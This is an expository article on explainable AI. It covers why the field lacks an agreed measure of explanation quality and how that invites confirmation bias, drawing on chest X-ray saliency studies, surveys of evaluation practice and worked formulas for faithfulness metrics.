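# Why explainable AI has no agreed measure of explanation quality, and how that feeds confirmation bias

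## Explanations of AI systems, and confirmation bias

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a given output. It is most needed for deep neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. An XAI method takes such a model and one of its outputs and returns an explanation, such as a coloured overlay on an image, a list of weights or a sentence. Developers often show the explanation beside the output, hoping that a doctor or loan officer will notice when the model is wrong.

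That hope depends on the explanation being good, and researchers have not agreed how to measure that. It also depends on people reading the explanation with an open mind. Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people often favour evidence for what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. If nobody can say how good an explanation is, readers can easily interpret it to fit their existing beliefs.

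### One X-ray, several kinds of explanation

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models to read chest X-rays, using images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each model scores an image for each of fourteen findings, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and flags a finding when its score passes a threshold. The models ranked images well. On average across findings, an X-ray with the finding scored higher than one without it about 84% of the time. But 47% to 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and the hospital, so a doctor who sees a flag has good reason to ask what produced it.

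A heatmap colours the regions of the image that contributed most to the score. Grad-CAM, a common way of making one, uses the network's last layer of image features. In one of the two models, this layer is a 10 × 10 grid covering the X-ray, with 1,024 feature values in each cell. Grad-CAM weights each feature by how strongly the pneumothorax score responds to it, adds up the weighted values in each cell, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray.

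Heatmaps are a kind of feature attribution, a method that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The features can be the words of a text, the entries in a patient's record, or the pixels or patches of an X-ray. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing these numbers.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain a model's score for an image, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, using only a limited number of patches and counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The patches' weights in that sum are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the image,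 there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully, and that patches cannot express a property of the whole picture, such as its tint.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's value as the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose the average pneumothorax score is 0.05, and one X-ray shows two things that matter, a plastic drain in the chest and a displaced lung edge. Knowing only about the drain raises the expected score to 0.65, knowing only about the lung edge raises it to 0.25, and knowing about both raises it to 0.75. The drain adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. The lung edge adds 0.20 if it comes first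 and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.75.

This calculation can be exact when there are only a few features. With many features, there are too many combinations to compute, so software samples them, often assuming that the features are independent. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) add in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that a feature's SHAP value shrinks when the model also receives features closely correlated with it. A feature that drives the output can therefore rank low.

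A counterfactual explanation reports a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works.

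The counterfactual for an X-ray is another image. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, 2021) make one with a second network that compresses an X-ray into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They change the code in small steps in the direction that lowers the model's score, rebuild the image at each step and show the images as a short animation. If the model has flagged an enlarged heart, the viewer should see the heart shrink as the score falls.

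The second network also influences the picture. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another, so a viewer cannot separate the features the classifier responds to from those the image generator tends to produce. Their method uses no generator. It finds a similar image that the classifier labelled diseased, extracts the pixel values that were sufficient for that label, and shifts a small region of the healthy-looking image towards them until the label changes. The result need not resemble any real disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this an advantage when auditing a model, because a medically meaningless edit that changes the label exposes a fault.

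### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the standard terms for two properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Neither property guarantees the other. They give the example of a text generator that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's actual computation.

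Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection. To check an explanation, a person would have to know already how the model reached its output, and would then have no need of the explanation. A person's approval therefore measures plausibility. The argument is hard to refute for large networks, because their workings provide no ready-made ground truth to compare an explanation with.

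Pneumothorax shows what follows. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays with the label "pneumothorax" also show a tube, and a model can score well by detecting the tube. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports experiments on two large X-ray collections in which performance dropped once the researchers excluded images with drains. A model with this flaw is least useful for the patient who needs it most, the one whom nobody has treated yet. Now let a doctor look at a heatmap without knowing whether the model has the flaw or whether the heatmap is accurate:

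| The model's score depends on | The explanation is | The heatmap highlights | To the doctor it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lung edge (sound) | accurate | the lung edge | right |
| the drain (flawed) | accurate | the drain | odd |
| the lung edge (sound) | inaccurate | something else, perhaps the drain | odd |
| the drain (flawed) | inaccurate | something else, perhaps the lung edge | right |

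An odd heatmap can come from a flawed model with an accurate explanation or a sound model with an inaccurate one, and a doctor cannot tell which from the heatmap alone. A heatmap that looks right is no more reliable, because a flawed model and an inaccurate explanation can together produce one. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) distinguish the same four combinations of model and explanation. By their count, a viewer who judges by appearance reaches a correct conclusion in only one of them, when the model is sound and the explanation is accurate. A doctor who blames the model for an odd heatmap will sometimes be right too, but only by luck.

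Researchers also face this ambiguity. Cohen and colleagues compared heatmaps with outlines that experts had drawn around each finding, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For pneumothorax, one model separated sick from healthy reasonably well, with a ranking score of 0.78, but the four explanation methods scored only 0.01 to 0.03 for overlap. The model might have used irrelevant features or picked up some other condition, or the outlines might have been wrong. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they could not conclude which was in error. One of their radiologists suspected that the model was detecting the chest tube. They thought this was consistent with the low overlap, and suggested that images shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels no longer showed the fine detail at the edge of the lung. Their account is sensible, but it came from medical knowledge that the heatmaps did not contain.

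*Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) has a similar problem. It compares a counterfactual method with three heatmap methods on CT scans, and the results conflict. We can conclude that the heatmap methods failed if we assume that the classifier uses the right feature, but the explanations were meant to show whether it does.

A heatmap can look right even when the model's answer is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much attribution fell inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A value of 1 means the attribution is spread evenly over the image. For their convolutional network, the older and more common type of image model, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. At the hospital that supplied the training data, a correct flag scored higher than a wrong one on this measure 48% of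 the time, no better than chance, compared with 65% for the model's own confidence. At a Vietnamese site, the figures were 62% for the heatmaps and 69% for confidence.

The measure is crude because it checks only for the chest, not the lesion, and Chapagai and colleagues did not show radiologists the heatmaps. A wrong flag is also an imperfect sign of a flawed model, since a sound model makes some mistakes and a model that detects drains is often right. Even so, the finding removes the simplest defence of heatmaps, that they will usually look wrong when the model's answer is wrong.

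In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used expert markings during training to try to make models' heatmaps land where experts wanted them. Their methods helped models cope with data unlike the training data, but the size of the benefit was not strongly related to how far the attribution had moved towards the marked features. Later work has not settled how to check faithfulness either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on models that process text, describes this as an open validation problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions vary across tasks and models.

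### Three levels of evaluation

If looking at an explanation is not enough to judge its quality, someone has to test it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the tests into three levels, and most later work uses this scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. For example, radiologists diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts how many errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much an explanation from another human helps. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive because experts' time is scarce.

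Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or look at an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. Choosing between explanations measures how plausible people find them, while predicting the output requires the explanation to contain some information about the model.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A computer calculates a proxy for explanation quality, such as how few features the explanation uses or how much the model's score drops when software deletes the highlighted pixels. These proxies are easy to compute, and Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use them. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy suitable only when human experiments have already shown that it tracks something people need. Without those experiments, a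 high score shows only that the explanation does well on the proxy.

The levels can give conflicting results within a single project. Cohen and colleagues used overlap with expert outlines as a proxy, and found that some settings of their method raised the overlap but made the animations look worse, with changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. In a study closer to the real task, two radiologists each judged 240 of the model's positive predictions, half of them false, once with standard heatmaps and once with the new method. On a five-point scale, the new method raised their confidence in true predictions by 0.15 and in false ones by 0.04, though the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in false predictions to be lower, and took this as a warning about overconfidence.

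Explanations can succeed at the top level without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions accompanied by highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation misdescribed the model. A hospital that wants fewer misdiagnoses might accept such a system, but a developer could not use its explanations to find the cause of a fault.

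### What psychologists mean by confirmation bias

Much of the later research grew out of an experiment that Wason (1960) reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set he told them whether it obeyed the rule, and they announced their answer when they felt sure. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will tend to try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" every time and grow confident in a wrong answer. Only six people found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one reached no conclusion.

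Wason took this as a failure to look for disconfirming evidence. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave a milder reading, that people follow a "positive test strategy" of testing cases in which they expect the property to appear. This is often a good way to discover a wrong guess. If the true rule were narrower than the guess, some of the proposed sets would soon get a "no". But Wason's rule was broader than almost any guess, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* finds that later studies generally support Wason's account of what people do, but notes that solving the problem does not strictly require trying to disconfirm a guess.

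The dispute matters for explanations because a sincere developer can still run only positive tests. Suppose she believes that her model detects collapsed lungs, and she checks this by viewing heatmaps for patients who have one. If nearly all of them also have a drain on the same side, a highlighted patch there fits equally well with the model detecting the drain. Images with only a drain or only a collapsed lung would help her tell which it detects, but her belief gives her no particular reason to open them.

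Confirmation bias affects how people judge evidence as well as which evidence they choose to look at. In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. Both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing and criticized the other study. Both also reported holding their original views more strongly afterwards. The psychologists called this biased assimilation. Because the experimenters had chosen the evidence, a biased search could not have caused the effect.

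In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief, expectation or hypothesis one holds, which covers both kinds of behaviour. It helps to divide this further into biased search, biased interpretation and biased weighting. Biased search affects which evidence a person collects, as with the developer who opens only certain images. Biased interpretation affects what a person thinks the evidence means. A radiologist who already suspects a collapsed lung reads a vague smear near the top of the chest as the lung edge, where a colleague without the suspicion would see a smear. In biased weighting, the meaning is clear but the person counts the evidence unequally, accepting a heatmap that agrees with her and dismissing one that disagrees as a software glitch. Some unequal weighting is reasonable, since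 a person who is unsure how reliable a source is has grounds to doubt it when it contradicts something she knows well.

Wan and colleagues say confirmation bias needs two things: a hypothesis in the person's mind, and outside evidence that the person can read as supporting it. Explanations supply this evidence in an especially misleading form, because they describe the model but people easily take them to describe the world. Warm colours over the left lung, for example, mean that the model's pneumothorax score depended on those pixels, but a doctor who already suspects disease there may see them as a second opinion. For one common network design, the map is closer to a repeat of the score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the values in the full Grad-CAM map, before the method drops the negative ones, add up to a fixed multiple of the score, apart from a constant. The map also shows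 where the evidence lies, but in their data the location was little help in judging whether the model's flag was correct.

Over-reliance differs from confirmation bias, though the two are often hard to separate in studies of explanations. It means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and it requires no prior belief about the case. A tired radiologist may have formed no view of an image and still accept the model's flag because it comes with a tidy heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research by van der Waa and colleagues in which people more readily trusted predictions that came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

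Confirmation bias can also make people rely too little on a model. A radiologist convinced that a lung is healthy may use an odd heatmap as grounds for rejecting a correct flag. To distinguish confirmation bias from simple over-reliance, an experimenter has to record what people believe before they see the explanation. If explanations raise acceptance by the same amount whatever people believed beforehand, that points to over-reliance. If confirmation bias is the cause, the effect should depend on whether the explanation agrees with the earlier belief. That belief may also be about the model rather than the patient. A developer who has spent a year building a model may expect it to work, and her trust in a bad output can look like simple over-reliance unless the experimenter asked what she expected.

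## Why a standard measure keeps being named as future work

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that there was "little consensus" on what interpretability means in machine learning or how to evaluate it. They thought most researchers relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They left open which automatic proxies suit which real tasks, but suggested finding out with a grid that has a row for every task, such as diagnosing pneumonia, and a column for every explanation method. Each cell would record how well people perform that task with that method. With enough cells filled, a researcher could see which tasks need similar explanations and predict which method to try on a new one. They warned that the grid would be expensive, because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

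Reviewers have repeated the complaint ever since. Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, wrote that there were "no agreed metrics for the quality of explanation methods", a statement they took from a 2019 survey by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso. They also found that researchers had not agreed on how to test explanations with people, including what tasks to set, how many participants to recruit and what to ask them. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) compares eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and finds no shared vocabulary. It also finds that some metrics have definitions but no code. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of software that adjusts itself and explains its adjustments, reports that there is still no unified standard for evaluating explanations.

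Repeating the claim that the field has no agreed measure does little to prove it, because reviewers borrow from one another. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists the lack of consensus as one of the field's problems, but takes its list from an earlier review. Counts of what researchers do in practice are better evidence.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Over time, quantitative evaluation slowly became more common and fewer papers relied on examples alone, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

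Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that a good explanation should have, but 73 of the 181 papers that evaluated explanations quantitatively measured only one. Often this was "coherence", their term for plausibility, meaning agreement with what people already know and believe. So a paper could count as having tested its explanations quantitatively when it had only tested whether they matched expectations.

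By 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues had found more than 400 metrics in the 362 publications they reviewed, so a shortage of metrics doesn't explain the lack of a standard. They included papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one and excluded those that only reused one, so the total shows how many metrics researchers have invented, not how many they use. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups by what they calculate. Eighteen groups target faithfulness directly and three more do so partly. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so a developer can learn that one heatmap scores 0.6 and another 0.5, but not whether either is good enough to show to a doctor. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on when to apply which metric, and they left three tasks for future work: finding out when metrics agree, setting thresholds and working out how to combine scores.

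### What stands in the way

The most basic obstacle is the lack of ground truth. Researchers can check a classifier's answers against patients' diagnoses, but they have no record of the model's reasoning to check a heatmap against. The usual workaround, which *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) describes, is to measure properties that a good explanation should have, but researchers then have to agree on those properties.

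Some tests try to supply a known answer to compare explanations against. These tests form the largest of the 41 groups, with 119 publications. People can provide the answer, as when radiologists outline the diseased area, but Dembinsky and colleagues point out that tests based on human answers tend to measure plausibility.

A researcher can also get the answer from artificial data, for example by building images in which a small planted mark alone determines the label, training a model on them and checking whether the heatmap highlights the mark. Nauta and colleagues stress that the researcher must first confirm that the model follows the planted rule, for example by showing that its accuracy is almost perfect. This tests faithfulness, and a failure is strong evidence against a method. A pass is harder to interpret, because the researcher has checked the method only where there was one obvious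 cue, and a model trained on hospital X-rays may combine many faint ones.

Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describe this problem at three levels. Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, nor standard definitions of particular kinds, such as feature attribution. Many methods also have settings whose meaning nobody has specified. LIME, for instance, requires the user to choose how close an altered copy of the input must be to the original to count heavily, but no one has said what aspect of the explanation this choice should control.

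Without a standard measure, disagreements between explanation methods are hard to settle. If LIME and SHAP rank the drain and the lung edge differently, each may have calculated its own quantity correctly. Choosing between them would require a definition of "contribution" that is independent of both methods.

Even the names of the properties vary. Zhou and colleagues use "fidelity" for a property that combines how truthful an explanation is with how much of the model it covers. Dembinsky and colleagues use the word for how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Nauta and colleagues call that "correctness" and reserve "fidelity" for a metric that checks whether the explanation, used as a small model itself, gives the same outputs as the original. An explanation can pass this check and still misdescribe the reasoning, since two models can reach the same answers in different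 ways. "Fidelity" scores from different papers may therefore measure different properties.

Moshkovitz and colleagues treat counterfactual explanations as an exception and a model for other methods, because their goal is explicit and anyone can check whether a method has met it. But a precisely defined explanation may still not be useful. For example, a bank could accurately tell an applicant that being ten years younger would have secured the loan, but the applicant can't act on that.

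People also want explanations for different purposes, which can conflict. Suppose the pneumothorax model does detect drains. Its developer needs an explanation that shows this, and can spend an afternoon studying it. A radiologist on a night shift has seconds to decide whether to believe one flag. An auditor cares more about patterns across thousands of patients than about that flag. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a person refused a mortgage may want only the main reasons, but may need a full list of factors in a legal dispute. The twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues include both completeness ("the whole truth") and compactness ("less is more"), so anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

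### What researchers publish and what users check

The remaining obstacle is that researchers may gain more from inventing an explanation method than from checking one. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that metrics usually appear in papers that introduce a new method. The person who designs the metric therefore often has a method to promote. Some methods, including many that generate counterfactuals, also optimize the same quantity they are later scored on. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it.

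Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure the field's priorities. They collected papers from six meetings of three leading machine-learning conferences, searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out those that were mainly about explaining models. This left 617. The same model then answered twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper:

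- 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution.
- 17% proposed a new evaluation metric.
- 56% reported a test of faithfulness.
- 11% gave a formal definition of what they meant by explainability or interpretability.
- 11% included a user study.

These figures fit the charge that the field rewards new methods, but they do not prove it. Machine-learning conferences favour new methods on most subjects, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give no comparison with another field. They also suggest that researchers avoid user studies because these are slow and expensive, but they acknowledge that this is anecdotal.

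The language model is a weaker point. To check it, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of its more than 12,000 questions themselves, chosen at random, and agreed with it on 88%. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors would hardly change the figure for new methods, but they could badly distort the small percentages. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in one of every twenty papers that lacked one, about four in ten of the studies it counted would not exist. It could also have missed some real ones. The share of papers with user studies stayed between 8.6% and 11.4% at all six meetings, which is mildly reassuring, although a model that made the same mistake everywhere would also produce steady figures.

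The pool of papers is also broader than the criticism. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they are mainly criticizing methods that claim to help people, not research on the inner workings of models for its own sake. But 19% of the papers they counted were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which studies those inner workings. Some of these papers may not need a user study, so the share of papers that should have included one but didn't is unknown.

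Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eighteen had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, sixteen because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, twelve respondents said they had used a quantitative metric and four a user study. Eight (23.5%) had not checked. Three of these were unsure whether the explanations were correct, and the other five assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations. Five is a small number, but their answers are the clearest link in the survey between the missing measure and confirmation bias. An explanation that is trusted only because it matches an expectation cannot count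 as evidence for that expectation.

Fifteen people compared explanations with expert knowledge, which was the most common check. This is better than no check, but it measures how plausible an explanation seems. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also caution that in earlier research, practitioners were enthusiastic about explanation tools they had misunderstood.

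Even if the 34 people surveyed were a random sample, the true share of practitioners who did not know how to check quality could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Seven in ten worked at universities, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals or banks. The questionnaire also did not ask people why they had not used metrics, so Moshkovitz and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that these matter to their work.

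### Three counts of human testing

A much lower figure than 11% also circulates. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research. They concluded that only 128 of these, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The three counts look contradictory until one sees how each team reached its figure:

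| Count | Papers | How the team found human studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from twelve conferences | People read every paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 about explaining models, from three conferences | A language model answered a question about every paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that matched keywords in a database | A keyword filter selected 253, and people read those | 0.7% |

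The filter explains part of the gap. A paper passed only if its title or abstract had "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The filter did not include "study", so it would exclude a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment, unless the paper also used one of the listed phrases there or in its title. It would also exclude a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Of the 253 papers that passed, Suh and colleagues set aside 16 as off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 of the remaining 237. They did not read the other 18,001, so their result is a minimum, and they claimed more in the paper's title than they showed.

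Suh and colleagues partly anticipated this, arguing that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human evaluations, the true figure would be only 7%. That check is reasonable, but a figure of 22% would require an error three times as large.

The filter may not explain all of that, because the papers also differ. Nauta and colleagues looked only at papers that introduced an explanation method, whose developers had reason to show that it worked. The Scopus search picked up any research paper with a phrase like "explainable AI" in its title or abstract. That includes papers that apply an existing method, for example by running SHAP on patient records to see which factors predict a disease, and few readers would expect such a paper to test SHAP on people. Suh and colleagues accept that human testing is unnecessary for some scientific uses and suppose that these are a small minority, but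 they did not count them. Nobody has separated the effect of the filter from the effect of the difference in papers, which would require reading a random sample of the 18,001 unread papers.

The difference between 22% and 11% does not show that human testing has declined. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision and language processing, and when Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their method to one recent conference in each of those fields, they found user studies in 19% to 20% of the papers. Neither count included conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. Probably between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at major AI conferences test explanations on people. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall.

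Even these figures make the field look better than it is in one respect. A user study usually tests a particular explanation method, but validating a metric means comparing its scores with people's performance across several methods. None of the three teams counted how often researchers do that.

### One standard or many

Some researchers think the search for one standard is a mistake. Zhou and colleagues argue that no single metric can work for every explanation method, because the quality of an explanation depends on who is using it and what they want to know. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept that there may never be a gold standard, since the best evaluation varies by context and combines several methods.

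Speith and Langer support this by tracing the steps through which an explanation is supposed to work. It gives people information, the information helps them understand the system, and understanding helps them reach a goal such as making better decisions or trusting the system appropriately. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Accurate information may be too complicated to understand. People may also say they understand and then answer questions about the system wrongly. An explanation may even raise trust without improving understanding, simply because it makes the output look justified, and a researcher who measured only trust would record this as a success.

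The strong case against one universal score does not show that each purpose can do without an agreed measure. The quality of a classifier also depends on its purpose. A screening programme may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disease, while a surgeon about to operate may not. Researchers handle this by reporting misses and false alarms separately, which they can do because both are calculated from the same labels. Explainable AI needs several measures because explanations serve different purposes, but this does not explain why so few existing measures come with evidence that they predict success at any task.

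Moshkovitz and colleagues take this middle position. They reject a universal benchmark and propose that researchers validate automatic metrics for one task at a time. They treat the idea that stable or short explanations are better as a hypothesis. To test whether stable heatmaps help radiologists reject false alarms, for example, a researcher could score several heatmap methods for stability, give each to a group of radiologists, and see whether the groups with more stable heatmaps reject more false alarms. If they do, developers have some reason to use stability as a stand-in for explanation quality on that task. They would need new evidence before using it to judge explanations for debugging.

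This is close to filling in one row of the grid that Doshi-Velez and Kim described, and it has the same drawback. Each comparison needs several methods and enough radiologists to detect differences between them, and the result may not hold for another disease or hospital. Moshkovitz and colleagues see validated metrics as a way to complement human studies with fewer resources, not replace them. Their open problems also include the broader question of what the "ImageNet" of explainable AI would be, a reference to the image collection that became a common benchmark for image classifiers.

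One argument for waiting is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it, so agreement on explanations may emerge in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see clear progress as prediction errors fell. Explainable AI has no comparable signal, so researchers keep adding new methods without knowing which are improvements.

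The reply is convincing, but it applies to some purposes more than others. Researchers can use patients' diagnoses to check whether radiologists reject more false alarms, so decision support could have a signal of progress if enough people paid for the studies. There is no equivalent check for faithfulness outside artificial examples. A standard for decision support would not provide one, since the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, with its highlighted punctuation, could meet that standard without describing the model.

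## Automatic metrics and why they disagree

Researchers have no record of a model's reasoning, so they usually test faithfulness by changing the input and watching the output. If a heatmap highlights the pixels that the model relied on, removing those pixels should change the output. Many of the metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed use this idea. But researchers must still choose how to remove a pixel, how many to remove at once and what change to expect, and those choices often determine which explanation scores best.

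### What the metrics compute

In the formulas below, x is the input, f(x) is the model's output, and φ is the explanation, which assigns a number φᵢ to each feature i.

The deletion metric needs the model, the input and the order in which the explanation ranks the features. Software replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value called the baseline, such as black for a pixel, and records the output. It then replaces the top two, the top three and so on until no original feature remains. With n features, and with f₁ for the output after one replacement, f₂ after two and so on,

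Deletion = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs as features are removed in order of importance. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of baseline values and restores the features in the same order, so a high score is good. Both metrics depend only on the ranking of the features, not on the sizes of their attributions. Both also rely on the model's output still being meaningful when half of the input is missing.

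Correlation metrics use the sizes too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write out the formulas for eight faithfulness metrics. One of them, faithfulness correlation, draws many random sets S of k features, replaces each set with baseline values and compares the drop in output with the sum of the attributions:

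Faithfulness correlation = corr( f(x) − f(x without S), sum of φᵢ over S )

A score of 1 means that the drops rise exactly in step with the attributions, and −1 means the reverse. The comparison makes sense only if the effects of features roughly add up. Infidelity relies on the same assumption but is stricter, because the attributions have to predict the size of each change. It draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input and averages the squared error of the prediction φ·I:

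Infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Stability metrics test an explanation method by running it again on slightly altered inputs. Max-sensitivity, for instance, reports the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r of the input:

Max-sensitivity = largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Scoring an explanation by how little it changes between neighbouring inputs assumes that the model treats those inputs alike, which may be false. Suppose the model's output is the larger of two features. At (1.01, 1) it depends only on the first feature, and at (1, 1.01) only on the second. An explanation that accurately reports the model's local behaviour has to switch between them, so it scores badly, while a method that returns the same heatmap for every image scores perfectly.

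Localisation metrics compare a heatmap with an outline that a person drew around the object, and they never consult the model. In the pointing game, an image counts as a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the outline, and the score is the share of hits. Overlap metrics keep the pixels above some threshold as a region H and compare it with the object O:

Overlap = area shared by H and O / total area covered by H or O

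This kind of test assumes that the model uses the object. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library for explanation metrics, warn that an explanation can fail the test because the model ignores the object. For example, a pneumothorax model that detects chest drains ignores the lung edge, so an accurate explanation of it can fail. Unless a researcher has planted the object, the score measures plausibility.

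Sparsity metrics need only the explanation. A common one converts the attributions to shares, pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|), and computes their entropy:

Complexity = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The complexity score is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and highest when all features share it equally. It is based on the assumption that people find short explanations easier to understand, but it is a poor measure of simplicity for images. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ranked 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics and noticed that the sparsity metrics rated Grad-CAM and its relatives as complex, although these methods produce compact blobs that look simple. The formulas treat every pixel separately, so a few scattered dots score as simpler than one coherent patch.

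### Opposite verdicts on the same explanations

Deletion and faithfulness correlation are both supposed to measure faithfulness. A model with three features is enough to set them against each other:

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃

At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.1. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0, and deleting each feature on its own lowers the output by (0, 0, 0.1). Explanation A is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which splits the credit for the large term between x₁ and x₂. Explanation B is (0, 0, 0.1), which gives x₁ and x₂ no credit because deleting either one alone doesn't change the output.

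| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs as features go, in the explanation's order | 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with single-feature drops (higher is better) | −1 | +1 |

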